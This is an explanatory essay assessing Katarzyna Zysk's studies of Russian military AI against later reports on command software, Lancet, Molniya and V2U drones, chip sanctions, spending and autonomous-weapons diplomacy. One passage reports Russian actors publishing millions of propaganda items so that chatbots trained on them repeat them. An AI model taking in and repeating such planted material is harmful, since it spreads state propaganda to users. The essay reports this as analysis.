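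Zysk also questioned whether Russia needed to lead in AI, since moderately good AI connected to its existing missiles and other weapons might give it "a sharpened edge on the battlefield". She thought Russia would also face fewer ethical constraints at home. But she argued that better equipment brings a real advantage only if the armed forces also change their doctrine and organisation, and she did not know whether the Russian military could do that. Her earlier work on military reform was more useful for judging that than any technical knowledge of AI.

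The Australian Army Research Centre's *Evolving Geo-strategic Dynamics* (2021) summarised the article for an army audience and quoted the line about a sharpened edge. The summary credits Russia with a "strong ability" to experiment with new technologies, but Zysk wrote only that Russia had shown the ability.

### What did she add in 2021?

Nine months later Zysk wrote a chapter for *Advanced military technology in Russia* (2021), a Chatham House report by Bendett, Boulègue and colleagues. Her chapter explains how Russia organises military research and covers the steps between an idea and a weapon in more detail than the 2020 article. The report covers military AI in a separate chapter.

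She described Russia as modernising established weapons while experimenting with risky new technologies and building some of the results into existing systems. GUNID, a Defence Ministry directorate, coordinated research at Era and was supposed to keep it relevant to the armed forces. In 2014 the directorate's head said that industry had built many robots without considering what the services needed, and Zysk concluded that the products had been largely useless. GUNID later began asking military commands for their requirements and sending its staff to exercises and tests.

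By 2020 the Advanced Research Foundation was running 40 projects, 15 of which it had started the year before. Era had 14 priority fields, including AI. A ministry commission assessed 120 innovation projects in 2019 and approved 42. These numbers come from Russian officials and don't show how many projects produced anything soldiers could use. Zysk wondered whether the ministry could keep track of a network that, by GUNID's count, involved more than 1,200 organisations besides Era.

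The chapter also complicates her earlier emphasis on money. She cited Leonid Gokhberg, a Moscow specialist in innovation statistics, who thought Russian innovation was stagnating more because Russia used its funds badly than because it lacked them. If he was right, a bigger budget for the foundation would not have helped much on its own.

She was more cautious about hypersonic missiles this time. Some of their qualities "may be overestimated", she wrote, because they are no faster than existing ballistic missiles and conventional sensors can detect them for most of their flight. Richard Connolly, who wrote the report's chapter on Russia's new missiles, made a similar point about Avangard, whose main advantage is that it can manoeuvre. Russia may have been the first to deploy such a weapon, but its officials hoped to have only about 18 to 20 of them by the end of 2027.

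On AI, she left more room for dramatic change than she had in 2020. Progress was still gradual, but she saw the "hallmarks of a potentially disruptive shift", especially in autonomy and in the growing influence of algorithms on human decisions. She also warned against assuming that Russia would keep copying the United States, since its experiments might take it in another direction. Much would depend on how Moscow judged the advantages AI gave its rivals, and she thought it might misjudge them.

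## What has she found about Russian defence AI, and has it held up?

Zysk's fullest account of defence AI (the AI that armed forces and security services use) is *High Hopes Amid Hard Realities*. She wrote the 2023 study for the Defense AI Observatory, a research project at Helmut Schmidt University in Hamburg. In it, she describes Russia's leaders as determined to have military AI, though the country is badly placed to produce it. She published a revised version as a book chapter in 2024.

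There is now much better evidence for testing her conclusions, most of it from two reports by CSIS, a Washington think tank. *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare* covers the software that Russian commanders and drone crews use. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, from April 2026, covers the drones themselves. For both, CSIS followed more than 150 Russian Telegram channels, and for the second it also interviewed Ukrainian military personnel. Ukrainian experts supplied much of the technical analysis of captured drones, so some of the most striking claims depend on Ukrainian accounts of Russian weapons.

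### Hope and fear

Zysk attributed Russia's pursuit of AI to the two motives she had described in 2020, ambition and fear. Russia hoped to narrow the gap with Western armed forces quickly, and Putin said in 2021 that AI could bring a breakthrough in hypersonic missiles, lasers and robots. Russia also feared that its opponents would make such advances first and exploit weaknesses that AI had created. At worst, their advances might upset the nuclear balance and threaten Russia's existence.

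The full-scale invasion of Ukraine strengthened both motives. Russia had lost so many soldiers and weapons that it needed a quick way to make up for the losses, and Ukraine was already using drones and face recognition against Russian troops. At the end of 2022, Putin called for a wide range of AI-enabled drones and said that every soldier should have access to the information the drones collected.

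Zysk's evidence for the motives comes largely from speeches, strategy papers and military journals, which show how Russian leaders and officers justify spending on AI. CNAS (2024) found Russian thinking about AI consistent with that of other major powers, so the motives are not unique to Russia. Putin's later decisions fit her account. CSIS reports that in June 2025 he ordered Russia's next ten-year armament programme to focus on bringing advanced technologies, particularly AI, into its weapons on a large scale.

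### Automation and "intellectualization"

Russian writers distinguish two things that people often call AI. "Automation" covers remotely controlled weapons and machines that carry out set tasks by themselves. "Intellectualization" means adding machine learning, in which a program learns patterns from data instead of relying only on programmed rules. The aim is a system that can adapt, improve itself and make decisions when a situation changes quickly.

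The Soviet Union was already building automated weapons, and Zysk considered Russia more advanced in automation than in intellectualization. One of her examples is the Don-2N radar station near Moscow, which automatically detects incoming nuclear warheads and passes the information to anti-missile launchers.

This distinction helps in judging Russian announcements, because a weapon that officials advertise as AI may use methods that are decades old. Zysk does not always keep to it. She gives the Soviet Granit anti-ship missile as an example of automation but also says it had "AI algorithms". As in 2020, she lists many weapons without explaining what the AI in them does. The list is good evidence of what interested the Russian military, but much weaker evidence that it had working machine learning.

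### Where has Russia used AI?

Command was one of the main fields covered in the 2023 study. Russia was developing ISBU, a system that would combine information from many sources and suggest courses of action to commanders. It was reportedly first tested in a large exercise in 2019.

Zysk was right that command would be a priority, but progress since then has come from simpler software. CSIS found that Russia had shifted from building a single system for the whole military to building small programs for particular tasks. The best example is Glaz/Groza. A drone operator marks a target on the screen, and the program sends its coordinates to a tablet that calculates how the artillery should aim. The operator then marks where the first shell lands, and the program corrects the aim. This has cut the time between finding a target and hitting it from hours to minutes.

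Little of this seems to need AI, since the program takes coordinates from the drone's data and calculations from stored firing tables. According to CSIS, the Russian military considers its AI for analysing images and sound fairly mature, but its AI for analysing text is still experimental. A system that could read reports and advise a general is therefore some way off. Russian doctrine also leaves the final decision to human commanders. In early 2025 Russian military scholars estimated that their forces were one and a half to two years behind Ukraine in software for managing drones.

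Zysk wrote that Russia was applying elements of AI and autonomy to the guidance of the Sarmat intercontinental nuclear missile. This remains uncertain. CNAS thought Russia was likely to use AI in its nuclear forces, but that was a forecast, and Russia is unlikely to publish the details.

Her evidence on AI in cyber operations is thin. She reported about 800 Russian cyberattacks on Ukraine in the first five weeks of the full-scale invasion, but did not show that any of them used AI. The British minister Pat McFadden has since said that Russia is trying to use AI to improve its attacks on British infrastructure, Russia.Post reported in June 2025. His statement supports her view of Russia's intentions, but gives little evidence of whether AI has made the attacks more effective.

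Her example of an influence operation was a fake video, made with AI, from March 2022 in which President Volodymyr Zelenskyy appeared to tell Ukrainians to surrender. Frontliner's *How Russia's approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine has changed* describes the video as very low in quality and says it had little effect on Ukrainians. According to RUSI's *Can AI help Russia Decisively Improve its Information War Against the West?*, Russian actors have since published millions of items of propaganda in the hope that developers will train chatbots on them and the chatbots will repeat them. Zysk correctly expected Russia to keep experimenting in this field, but it is much harder to show that these operations change what people believe.

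### Drones and the companies that make them

Russian AI has advanced most clearly in drones. In 2023 Zysk counted more than 100 types of unmanned vehicle in development, testing or use. In the 2024 revision she added the Lancet, a drone that flies to an area, looks for a target and crashes into it. Its makers intended it to do this without human guidance.

The Lancet's autonomy is still in doubt. One operator said he could switch on an AI feature called "Ira", which took over for the final approach. But Ukrainian specialists who examined footage of a Lancet attacking a Ukrainian sea drone thought a person had steered the Lancet to the end, according to CSIS.

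The Lancet is also a test of Zysk's long-held view that Russia's state-run system holds back innovation. In 2023 she thought officials were likely to choose AI projects for political reasons, and she doubted that Russia could copy the American practice of combining military and civilian research, because the two countries' political, economic and legal systems were so different.

The drone company Kronshtadt fits her argument well. It depended heavily on state defence contracts. It promised drones that would cooperate in swarms, but CSIS found no evidence that it had ever put a swarm into service. By August 2025 industry observers thought the company was heading for bankruptcy.

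ZALA Aero, which makes the Lancet, has done much better. It sells drones to both civilian and military customers, and its civilian software can spot fires and faults in energy installations from the air. CSIS found that Russian companies working in both markets had used AI most successfully, because they had more data and more chances to test their products. It reasonably inferred that ZALA's military drones use this software, partly because its name, IRRA, resembles the "Ira" that the operator described, though a similar name is not strong evidence.

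Volunteers and civilian engineers, working even further from the state's research centres, built the first Molniya strike drones in garage workshops from foam, plywood and commercial electronics. The state paid for mass production once the drone had proved useful. Zysk's 2023 study is mostly about ministries, state companies and official research centres, so little in it suggests that volunteers would become so important. She was largely right about the weaknesses of the official system, but her doubts about civilian technology reaching the military are now out of date.

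Chatham House's *Russia's struggle to modernize its military industry* (2025) also supports her. It found that the arms industry was struggling to build genuinely new and advanced weapons, and that sanctions and the war had made existing problems worse. The industry relied on Soviet-era systems and research, and its scientific base had kept most of the weaknesses of Soviet research. This is compatible with the findings on drones, because Chatham House was judging the whole arms industry, including complex weapons that take many years to develop, while small teams can build a Molniya from parts bought in shops or online.

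Sanctions have hindered Russian drone production less than Zysk expected. In 2023 she wrote that Russia would have trouble getting advanced microprocessors, and noted that the chipmaker Nvidia had suspended sales there. By 2024 she acknowledged that Russia was evading some of the restrictions. CSIS later examined records of 705 components that could support AI, taken from captured or downed Russian drones. US companies had made about 57 per cent of the processors and 69 per cent of the memory units. Many of the restricted chips that reach Russia now come through China and Hong Kong. Russian drones still depend heavily on foreign hardware, although Putin said in November 2025 that "critical dependence on foreign AI systems is unacceptable" (Jamestown Foundation, *Kremlin Adapting Western Chips for Military AI*).

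### How much is Russia spending?

Zysk had to rely on civilian figures because Russia does not publish its military AI spending. The amount would be hard to calculate even with access to the accounts, since AI is part of many weapons programmes and seldom a separate product.

The civilian figures fell sharply. In 2019 a government plan estimated that Russia would need to spend 56.8 billion roubles on AI over four years, or about 14.2 billion a year. The updated plan of December 2022 provided about 24.6 billion over seven years, or about 3.5 billion a year, which is about 75 per cent less. The planners also cut their forecast for the Russian AI market from 160 billion roubles to 14 billion.

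This comparison is imperfect because the 2019 figure was an estimate of what Russia needed and the 2022 figure was planned spending. The war was not the only cause either. In August 2020, Russian media reported that the government had cut a separate four-year AI budget from 124.8 billion roubles to 27.7 billion. Zysk attributed that cut to the pandemic and earlier sanctions.

She did not assume that military AI had suffered in the same way. Russia planned to raise the military and security services' share of its budget from 24 per cent in 2022 to about 33 per cent in 2023, and she thought this showed that it would protect defence at the expense of welfare and education. Chatham House expected defence spending to exceed 6 per cent of GDP in 2025. But most of this money could be going on soldiers' pay, shells and replacement tanks, so its effect on military AI is uncertain.

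The government has since set much higher civilian targets. It wants companies to invest 850 billion roubles a year in AI by 2030, up from 123 billion, according to CSIS. Given what happened to the 2019 plan, these targets are weak evidence of what Russia will spend.

### Russia's position on autonomous weapons

Zysk described Russia's position on lethal autonomous weapon systems, which can select and attack targets without human intervention, as ambiguous. Officially, Russia considers it unacceptable for humans to lose meaningful control of such weapons. But it also argues that it would be very hard to define "meaningful" without politicising the issue, and it has consistently opposed a binding ban. Zysk thought Russia opposed a ban partly because restrictions could slow its AI development and leave the country further behind.

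In July 2022 Russia told the UN that autonomous weapons could have advantages over human operators. It said the weapons would not feel fear, panic or a desire for revenge, and that their greater accuracy could spare civilians. It also counted moral and religious attitudes among human weaknesses. Zysk thought the argument about civilians sounded shallow when Russia was systematically attacking them in Ukraine. The code of AI ethics that Russia approved in 2021 was only a set of recommendations and did not apply to the military. She concluded that ethics were unlikely to slow Russian development much.

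The strongest support for that conclusion is the V2U, a drone that carries a warhead of up to three kilograms and uses a camera and a small Nvidia computer to look for targets. V2Us that Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 had mobile-network modems, so an operator could have communicated with them. Those from October and November had no modem or other means of outside communication, so nobody could have controlled them after launch. CSIS concluded that Russia had probably used a fully autonomous weapon in combat.

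CSIS also describes an incident in May 2025 in which seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route, circled over a group of vehicles and civilians, and then attacked. This is weaker evidence than the absence of modems in other V2Us, because V2Us from the following two months still had modems and an operator might have intervened. If CSIS is right about the V2U, Russia has used the kind of weapon that it officially calls unacceptable.

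Russian law is unlikely to prevent this, since a draft AI law from March 2026 exempts defence and security. CSIS notes that Russian officials have argued for minimal restrictions on fully autonomous weapons, while China has repeatedly stressed the need for international limits. This supports Zysk's reading of Russian diplomacy.

### Has Russia caught up?

Zysk repeated her 2020 forecast that Russia was unlikely to become a world leader, but added that its AI-enabled weapons and influence operations would be a growing challenge for NATO and the European Union.

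The first part of the forecast has been right so far. T-invariant's *"Sovereign" Means Military* (2025) found Russia falling behind in both supercomputers and large language models, the technology behind chatbots. CSIS found that Russia was not trying to compete at the frontier of AI. Russian developers mostly adapt American, European and Chinese models that anyone can download, such as Llama, Mistral and Qwen. This saves Russia the cost of building its own, and small drones can hit targets without the most advanced language model.

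The second part has also held up, though Russia has moved faster than Zysk expected. She saw "a high degree of uncertainty" about whether it could adopt military AI widely in the short or medium term. That was reasonable at the time. As of September 2022, CNA (2022) had found no sign in open sources that Russia was using AI in Ukraine, although it warned that AI is hard to spot from outside.

Three years later Russia was using simple AI in large numbers of cheap drones, including all mass-produced versions of the Molniya. The operator chooses a target, and if jamming cuts the signal, the drone uses its camera to follow the target and complete the attack. It cannot tell a tank from a lorry and follows a moving object that stands out from its background. The first Molniyas reportedly cost about $300, compared with around $50,000 for a Lancet. In September 2025 Russia reportedly launched about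 2,200 Molniya-2s and 400 Lancets. Use on this scale shows that the technology is no longer experimental, although the figures don't show how many drones hit their targets or needed AI to do so.

Her doubts about wide adoption are therefore out of date for cheap drones but still reasonable for the rest of the armed forces, where there is much less evidence of working AI.

The record is mixed on Zysk's older question of whether the Russian military could change its organisation to suit new technology. Many commanders were slow to adapt to drones, and volunteers set up their own schools to train operators. In August 2024 the Defence Ministry created Rubicon, a combat unit that also trains other units, and in 2025 it established a separate branch for unmanned systems. Zysk thought Russia needed changes of this kind. But training is still uneven, and CSIS reports that some contract soldiers get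 only three weeks before going to the front.
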